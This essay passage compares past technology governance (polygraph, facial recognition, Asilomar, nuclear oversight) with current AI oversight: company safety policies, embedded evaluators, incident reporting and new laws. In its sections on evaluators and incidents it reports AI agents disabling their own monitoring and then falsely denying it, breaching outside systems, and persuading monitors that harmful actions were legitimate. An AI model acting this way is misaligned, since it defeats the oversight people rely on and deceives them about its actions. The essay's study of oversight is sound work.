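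The essay uses nuclear physics as one example of the limits of self-restraint. In 1939 Leo Szilard urged his colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission, and some journals agreed to hold papers back. Soviet physicists noticed the missing papers, concluded that a nuclear weapon was a real possibility and pressed Moscow harder to take it seriously.

### The lie detector and the face scanner

Aidinoff and Kaiser's counterexample is the polygraph, which spread for decades without effective oversight. In 1921 John Larson, a physiology student and police officer in Berkeley, California, built a machine that recorded a suspect's blood pressure continuously during questioning. He tried it on the residents of a boarding house after a diamond went missing. One woman's blood pressure dropped sharply, and after days of further questioning she confessed. Newspapers named the machine the "lie detector",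 to Larson's dismay. Berkeley's police chief, August Vollmer, hoped it would make his force, which the public considered corrupt, look more scientific.

Judges were more sceptical. When a murder defendant, James Frye, offered a polygraph test as evidence in 1922, the court rejected it because scientists did not generally accept the method. The ruling kept such evidence from juries but did not protect job applicants. By the early 1980s American employers were giving over a million tests a year, compared with between 200,000 and 300,000 in 1965, although a 1983 review for Congress found little evidence that such screening worked. Applicants took the tests but did not otherwise accept them.

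The essay slightly overstates its case when it describes the polygraph as free of democratic control. Some states restricted it, and in 1988, 67 years after Larson's experiment, Congress barred most private employers from using it, with exceptions such as security firms. The law exempts federal, state and local governments, according to the Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #36* (2008). By September 2026, the Pentagon had tested roughly 50 members of its Joint Staff while trying to find the source of leaks, according to Loving's *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests* (2026). Software that judges honesty from a person's voice or face now faces the same criticism as the polygraph, that it lacks scientific support, according to Sternstein's *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (2026).

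Aidinoff and Kaiser think facial recognition is following the polygraph's path. American police forces can buy it without any regulator having approved it. When the federal standards institute tested nearly 200 algorithms, it found that false matches were a hundred times more common for Black men from West Africa than for white men from Eastern Europe. Police in Florida arrested Richard Dillon in 2023 after a match, although he told them he had been more than 300 miles away. His was one of over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026).

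Courts have again become a main check. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", and let a wrongly jailed man sue the detective, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The man's complaint says police policy treated a face recognition match as no more than a lead. Such a lawsuit can compensate one person and warn other detectives, but only after the arrest.

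The parallel between facial recognition and the polygraph is closer on oversight than on the technology itself, because facial recognition often does identify the right person. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) credits cameras in Croydon, in south London, with 173 arrests in about six months. Even allowing for the Home Office's promotion of the technology, police have a much better argument for facial recognition than they ever had for the polygraph, and they are much less likely to give it up.

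### What is different about AI

An AI model is a file, and anyone with a copy can make another. Asilomar's containment rules and the IAEA's inspections relied on keeping physical things in place. American inspectors could trace the poisonous elixir of 1937, but nobody could recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Encryption is the nearest precedent, and attempts to control it failed. Hatz describes proposals to control the advanced chips used to train AI as governments control uranium, which would allow part of the nuclear lesson to apply to AI. But chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and controlling them may do little once someone has released a finished model.

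Private companies build the leading AI models, and this weakens the lesson of Asilomar and the 1976 NIH guidelines most. NIH could bind university biologists because it paid for their research. AI companies do not depend on such grants, and they hold most of the evidence outsiders need to judge them. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, says it could publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help its competitors. Drug and aircraft makers are also private, but regulators see their data because the makers cannot sell a product without approval, so private ownership weakens the lessons from medicines and aviation less.

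AI also has a very wide range of uses. The FDA can ask whether a drug is safe and works for a particular illness, and Parliament could set one limit for embryo research. A single AI model may write software, answer medical questions and help a pupil cheat, so no one test or limit covers it. It is also unclear who should be consulted about an AI model, because it has no equivalent of the Östhammar residents who knew they lived near a waste site. The lessons apply better to particular uses of AI, such as police cameras or hiring software, because a legislature can more easily identify who gains and who bears the risk. Congress regulated a particular use when it banned most lie detector tests at work but left other uses of the same measurements, such as blood pressure, alone.

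AI reached mass use before most governments had decided how to regulate it. In Britain, by contrast, Parliament voted on embryo research before doctors could offer most of the treatments it promised. David Collingridge, who studied the control of technology, argued in 1980 that a new technology is easy to change before anyone knows what it will do, but hard to change by the time its effects are clear. Because AI is already in wide use, the lesson of the 1974 pause is weaker. In 2023 an open letter called for a pause in advanced AI development, and Vermeer notes that even many of its signatories ignored it. GM soya and the polygraph are closer precedents. The polygraph is somewhat encouraging, since Congress removed it from most workplaces when employers were giving more than a million tests a year.

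The speed of AI progress makes slow deliberation harder. In METR's tests, the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need, is doubling about every 3.6 months (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Cambridge passed its ordinance two years after Asilomar. If the trend held for two years, the tasks AI could complete would become about a hundred times longer. They would double in length in the four months that the Cambridge board spent studying the question.

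*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions behind these figures and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The task lengths were much less certain and could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The tests mostly cover software work, and a model that can do a task a hundred times longer is not a hundred times more dangerous. Even so, rapid change makes safety evidence go out of date sooner. A test of one AI model may reveal little about its successor, whereas the bacterium that experts judged harmless in 1977 had not changed three years later. Cambridge's standing committee, which reviews new work as companies propose it, is therefore a better guide for overseeing AI than a one-off conference.

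Some AI systems also carry out long tasks without a person approving each step. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that policies fail when they treat AI as a mere tool, because no single person can fully predict or be held responsible for its effects. Engineered bacteria, which could have multiplied after escaping, and the 737 MAX's software, which worked against its pilots, are partial precedents, but neither could make a plan. This difference makes the lesson from accident investigation less applicable, because investigation works best when a failure can be traced to a part or a decision. The case for holding a company responsible is less affected, since Congress could blame Boeing for the MAX without showing that anyone there had wanted the plane to dive.

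### Three objections to learning from history

Famous cases are not a fair sample of technologies. Vermeer chose his four cases chiefly because influential people were already proposing them as models. Historians mostly overlook technologies that people accepted without a long dispute. Some of the scholars Hatz reviewed add that there has been only one nuclear age, which nobody can rerun with different rules.

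A biased sample cannot show how often a method works, but it can show that a general claim is false. For example, the break-up of the Atomic Energy Commission disproves the claim that ending a dual mandate always restores confidence. Comparing closely similar cases also reduces the problem of bias. Comparing Cambridge with neighbouring Somerville is informative even though Cambridge became famous.

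People may also choose the analogy that suits their conclusion. Someone who wants an international agency for AI can cite nuclear power, someone who wants a pause can cite genetic engineering, and someone who wants openness can cite the internet. Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026) warn in *AI is (not) the new* that vague comparisons lead to rules aimed at the wrong feature. If a politician calls AI a new printing press, she might mean that it spreads text widely, weakens established authorities or changes culture quickly, and each meaning suggests a different policy.

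They recommend that anyone drawing an analogy specify where the technology acts, on what principle and by what mechanism. "AI is like nuclear power" is hard to test, but "both depend on scarce equipment that inspectors can count" can be checked. The second claim is roughly true of training the largest models and false of running a copied one. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020), which discusses analogies between AI and economic policy, adds that modest conclusions are safer and that several analogies pointing the same way are stronger than one. The claim that self-policing is not enough meets both standards, since it is modest and both the nuclear and the biotechnology cases support it. The claim that strict rules attract an industry has less support, since it rests mainly on the Cambridge case. Agreement between cases is weaker evidence, though, if one person with a conclusion in mind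 picked them all.

The most serious worry is that officials will study how earlier technologies won public consent in order to manufacture that consent. Vollmer wanted the polygraph partly for its effect on his force's reputation, and Japan's nuclear regulator asked power companies to fill public meetings with supporters. When the Home Office announced its plans for facial recognition in November 2026, it quoted Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, who called the public consultation "absolutely necessary to ensure this new technology was acceptable to the wider public". The government had already paid to triple the number of camera vans, so the public could influence the conditions of use but probably not whether police used the cameras at all. The consultation did lead ministers to promise a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a police force from using the technology.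 That promise will matter more if Parliament passes the law and the watchdog is willing to go to court.

The best reply is that the earlier cases also help people recognise a staged consultation. The Cambridge board deliberated under the threat of a complete ban, and Swedish towns could refuse to take nuclear waste. A consultation that gives people no power to refuse is weak evidence of consent. Giving up the search for legitimacy would not protect people either. Nobody asked the American public whether employers should use lie detectors, and before 1988 an applicant in most states could be rejected for refusing the test.

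## How do current ways of overseeing AI compare with those that lasted?

Cambridge, Massachusetts, requires firms doing genetic engineering to follow rules that the city wrote and explain their plans in person to a committee that can refuse them a permit. In the United States, a firm can train a more powerful AI model without a permit, and it mostly follows safety rules that it wrote itself. Most AI oversight is less than four years old, so nobody can know yet whether it will pass the twenty-year test. But people can already ask who writes the rules, whether the overseer is independent of those promoting AI and can stop anything, whether anyone investigates failures in public, and whether outsiders have a real say. As of December 2026, outsiders can see more of what AI companies do than they could a year ago, but they can rarely stop them.

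### Back to Asilomar

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, brought AI researchers and company leaders to the conference centre where biologists had met in 1975. They agreed on 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of participants. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind signed them. The principles included cooperation among developers so that nobody cut corners on safety, and strict controls on AI that could improve itself.

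NIH turned the biologists' statement into binding rules for its grantees, but no agency did the same for the AI principles. California's legislature endorsed them in 2018, but its resolution created no legal duty. That left the signatories to judge for themselves whether they were following them.

Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, place the 2017 principles in a tradition of expert meetings praised for producing consensus and containing public controversy. They argue that the process restricted public involvement, strengthened the industry's control over AI governance, and promoted longtermism, the view that protecting the distant future is a moral priority. The claim about public involvement is easy to support, because the organisers chose the guests, as Paul Berg had in 1975. The claim about longtermism is weaker, because the institute listed only five of the 23 principles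 under long-term issues, and others cover privacy and the sharing of wealth.

Since 2023 the leading AI companies have written detailed safety policies. *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace* describes a common method, the "if-then commitment". A company names a dangerous ability in advance, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. If the tests find that ability, the company must add the safeguards it promised before continuing development. This resembles the 1975 rule that more dangerous experiments need stronger containment.

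But NIH decided how much containment each experiment needed, whereas an AI company chooses its own threshold, runs the test and interprets the result. It can also rewrite its policy, as OpenAI did in April 2025, when it added that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Outside laboratories test some of OpenAI's models before release, but OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes this work as a supplement to the company's own evaluations.

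In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up its research but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the full report, which Anthropic kept private, gave a central estimate of just under two times but called more than two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private figures. METR's staff agreed in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public learned of this disagreement because Anthropic had let METR read the private report, but no outside body had the authority to settle it.

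### Guests inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let a team of outside evaluators work inside the company, and on 15 October Anthropic announced that six employees of the evaluator METR had started. They have company equipment and desks and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk team does, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside the largest banks.

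The fullest account of the terms of METR's access to Anthropic is by a Japanese journalist, 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. The METR team cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or, usually, the internal design of the models. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access see only what a narrow task requires and need the company's approval to publish. METR is on the highest tier and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can make it remove information in certain predefined categories and decides what belongs in them. METR may then tell the public whether it thought a deletion was justified and how much access it had.

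Anthropic says evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate, and it wants the money to come from governments or a fund with several donors. Neither source exists yet, so Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture directly for similar work. Drug companies also pay for much of the FDA's reviewing, but they cannot choose a different reviewer. Anthropic is discussing with METR and other nonprofits whether they could cover part of the cost themselves. By 15 December it plans to propose how governments could support evaluators, including with funding.

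OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. According to the Chinese financial site 金融界, in *OpenAI要把家底给外人看？* (2026), each has its own task:

- METR is looking for odd behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.
- Apollo Research is checking whether models secretly work against their developers.
- Goodfire is studying the signals inside a model during training.
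- Transluce is checking whether OpenAI's own safety tests would catch deception.

Staff who handle sensitive material must work in OpenAI's offices on its computers. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI may delete confidential information. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also let the company ask for a delay before publication. A committee of OpenAI's board can read the full reports.

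These projects are short. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working for four months. Apollo obtained the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Without such an explanation, readers of a censored report cannot tell how much is missing.

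In September, Altman promised evaluators "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's pilot as much more restrictive. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work and the choice of assessors but concludes that it falls short of the pledge. A company that offers access voluntarily can decide how much to offer.

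### What the evaluators found

METR's review of 20 October is the best evidence so far of what evaluators can do. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against human intentions. They worked under older terms that allowed Anthropic to veto the review or cut any part of it, but Anthropic did neither.

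The reviewers agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reliably detect a higher risk. For example, Anthropic's test of how well models could hide what they were doing missed other ways of getting past its monitoring, such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action was legitimate. Models later used such tricks in real incidents. The reviewers had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

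Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has close social ties to people at AI companies and has only the authority Anthropic chooses to give it. METR itself has disclosed the social ties and that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. The essay appeared a month before Anthropic published its terms, which give METR more freedom to publish than Gyges could have known. A captured evaluator is also unlikely to have written the October review. But Gyges is right about authority, since METR can tell the public about a danger but cannot order the company to remove it.

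The American nuclear industry's own inspectors had the same weakness at Peach Bottom, where the federal regulator finally shut the plant. METR publishes far more than those inspectors do, but when Anthropic redacted its November assessment, no regulator with the power to order a shutdown was required to read the redacted material.

### Who reports an accident?

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves), according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one of the cases OpenAI described on 20 October, an agent took a routine instruction as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

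Publishing such cases is valuable, and a company, like a pilot, will admit less if it expects to be punished every time. But pilots report to NASA, an outside body, whereas an AI company collects the reports about its own systems and decides when to publish them.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a portal holding Australian Medicare data, and the Australian government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Australia was relying on a foreign company to come forward, whereas Cambridge's 1977 ordinance required laboratories to report any unusual illness among their staff to the health commissioner.

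Between 30 July and 9 September Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had behaved badly by discounting signs that the systems were real and pursuing their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. The admission is credible because it embarrassed the company, but Anthropic was investigating its own models and its own mistake.

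AI has no equivalent of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes. The closest thing in the United States was a briefing on 15 September, when the House science committee met representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, METR and Hugging Face. Hugging Face hosts AI models and had suffered a breach during OpenAI's tests of unreleased models. Legislators could ask questions at the briefing, but an investigator would also have examined the logs.

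### Laws that ask for reports

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, is the most ambitious law on AI. Its strictest duties, which apply to "high-risk" uses such as hiring and policing, were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them by 16 months, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Transparency rules took effect on 2 August. For the general-purpose models behind chatbots, the act lets the European Commission fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and order it to restrict or withdraw a model.

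The European Commission's power to order the recall of an AI model is the nearest equivalent in AI to the FDA's power to refuse a drug. It is weaker because the Commission acts after release, and a company cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. The Commission also spends public money on building up Europe's AI industry, which gives it something like a dual mandate to promote and regulate AI. Japan's nuclear regulator had a similar conflict and rarely used its power to stop reactors. The EU law does better on input legitimacy, since an elected parliament and national governments agreed on it and can amend it, as they did this year.

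California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. The largest developers must publish their safety policies and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Most of the four categories of incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe, so a breach like the Australian one would probably not count. New York's law, due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers only 72 hours to report. Tanner and colleagues note that the two states have coordinated on what counts as an incident. Both states let companies write their own safety policies, and neither requires a licence. California can, however, fine a company that breaks its own published policy, a penalty that signatories of the 2017 principles did not face.

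In an executive order of 2 June 2026, President Trump created a voluntary system in which developers give the federal government up to 30 days' access to their most advanced models before release, and he expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order's only stated purpose for the 30 days is to decide which models the system covers, and that it puts the Treasury and security agencies in charge. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing body, has a consultative role through its parent agency. It also has separate agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Britain's AI Security Institute also depends largely on companies' cooperation. CAISI and the Institute have staff who can evaluate a model, but neither body can block its release.

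Yet in the summer of 2026 the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, which shows that a government can block a model without a licensing system. At a forum in July, participants said that allied countries wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American models. A drug company refused by the FDA knows what standard it failed to meet and can appeal. When a government blocks a model without such a procedure, the company and the public have less reason to accept the decision as fair, even if the danger is real.

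The administration is also a major customer for AI. Three days after the June order, Trump told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. Those limits may sometimes be safety measures, in which case the same officials would be asking companies for caution and penalising them for it.

### A scientific panel and a missing inspectorate

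The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all 193 member states, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. A new scientific panel of 40 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented its first report there. The experts argued that governments need evidence before they act, but that clear evidence may come too late. Bengio and Ressa declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's work.

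Before the meeting the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments ranked help with building their own AI capacity first, and most other groups ranked safety first. The dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027, and the panel has a three-year term. Neither can inspect a company. The panel can still give the public a source of evidence outside the companies, though Tucker, Dignum and colleagues argued in Tech Policy Press that its report did not establish the panel's independence.

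Several of the year's other international bodies both oversee AI and promote it. The AI for Good Global Commission, which a UN agency launched in July, includes heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Anthropic, and its first priority is getting more people online. China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries have agreed to establish, would offer help with developing AI as well as rules for it.

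OpenAI's leaders have asked for stronger oversight. In 2023 Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts", able to inspect systems and restrict their use. According to Kalak (2026), in *Sam Altman called for the creation of an "IAEA for artificial intelligence"*, Altman repeated the idea in New Delhi in February 2026 but described a body that would coordinate risk assessment and transparency, which sounds milder than the 2023 proposal.

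The IAEA has lasted nearly seventy years, but it has less power than the proposals sometimes assume. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, explains that it can inspect and report but cannot punish. When inspectors confirmed Iran's secret nuclear work, the UN Security Council imposed the penalties. The deal that followed was badly weakened after the United States left it in 2018. The chemical weapons inspectorate has the same limit. It found in 2021 that Syria had broken the rules, but Russia's support for Syria blocked tougher measures in the Security Council. Wasil adds that governments created the IAEA after Hiroshima showed everyone the danger, while experts still disagree about the dangers of AI. He nevertheless thinks inspection is worthwhile because reliable information gives governments a basis for negotiating.

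Hatz and a co-author doubt that governments could repeat the nuclear bargain, in which countries accepted inspection in return for nuclear technology. Inspectors can tell reactor fuel from bomb material, but AI has no obvious "weapons-grade" version, and nobody can yet reliably verify that an advanced model is safe. The IAEA also promotes nuclear technology, so an AI agency closely modeled on it would have to both promote and inspect AI.

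A more practical approach is to borrow the IAEA's tools without its structure. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examined 24 of them. She asked of each how technically complex an AI version would be, whether it would need several countries to cooperate, who would want it, and how soon it could start. Three examples show the range:

| IAEA tool | Version for AI | Feasibility |
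|---|---|---|
| Database of public information, which analysts check and use in yearly reviews of each country | A public database of model releases, patents, chip shipments and incidents | High: researchers could start without anyone's consent |
| Voluntary reports beyond what a country's agreement requires | Companies publish more about misuse, outside audits and test results | Medium: depends on the companies' willingness |
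| Complete inventory of a site's nuclear material | Confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre | Low: needs a body with power to demand it |

The most feasible tool is a public database, which companies cannot block, but it can only collect what they or someone else has made public. Inspectors would learn much more from the inventory, but it would need authority that AI oversight lacks. The IAEA is reliable because it compares such sources with one another. A public database alone could expose contradictions in a company's statements, but not a project the company had kept secret.

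### What outsiders get to decide

Few of these arrangements give ordinary people a formal role, as a comparison with two older ones makes clear:

| Arrangement | Who writes the rules? | Independent of promoters? | Can it stop anything? | Public investigation of failures? | Outsiders' say |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge's biosafety committee | City council | Yes | Yes, by refusing a permit | City questioned Biogen after the 1982 spill | Residents studied the issue before the council voted |
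| American aviation | Congress and the FAA | Since 1996 | Yes | Yes, by a separate board | Public comment on rules |
| AI companies' safety policies | The company | No | Only its own models | Company chooses what to publish | None required |
| Evaluators inside companies | A contract with the company | Partly | No | Some findings, after redaction | Experts only |
| EU AI Act | Parliament and governments | Partly | Yes, after release | No separate investigator | Elections and consultations |
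| California's SB 53 | State legislature | Yes | No | Reports go to a state office | Elections, and anyone may report an incident |
| US voluntary framework | President | No | No formal power | No | Elections |
| UN panel and dialogue | Sets no binding rules | Mostly | No | No | Written submissions |

Companies have tried to consult people directly. In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to experiment with democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. That year Meta and Stanford University brought together about 1,500 people from four countries to discuss chatbots. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained an experimental model on the result. The public's list overlapped with Anthropic's by about half. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for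 disabled people, to the list that guided its commercial models.

One principle is a small but real effect, and OpenAI also made some changes to its written guidance for models after surveying about 1,000 people in 2025. But the companies chose the questions and decided which answers to adopt. They asked how a chatbot should behave but not whether to build more powerful models, much as the organisers at Asilomar in 1975 left out whether to do genetic engineering at all. Participants in the companies' exercises had no power to refuse anything, unlike Östhammar's councillors, who could refuse the nuclear waste.

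Governments have gone a little further. In early 2024 Belgium recruited 60 residents by lot to advise on the EU's approach to AI, but nobody had to follow their advice. That March, Taiwan's digital ministry texted randomly chosen people to invite them to discuss online scams, including advertisements that used AI to fake celebrities. About 450 took part. They favoured making platforms verify who was paying for an advertisement, and in July the legislature passed a law requiring it.

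Taiwan is the clearest case of a panel's advice on AI becoming binding on companies. The panel may not have caused the law, because the government was already under pressure to act on fraud. The question was also much easier than most in AI, since hardly anyone defends using fake celebrities to sell shares. But the ministry consulted people before it settled the rules, and the legislature could compel the platforms to obey them.
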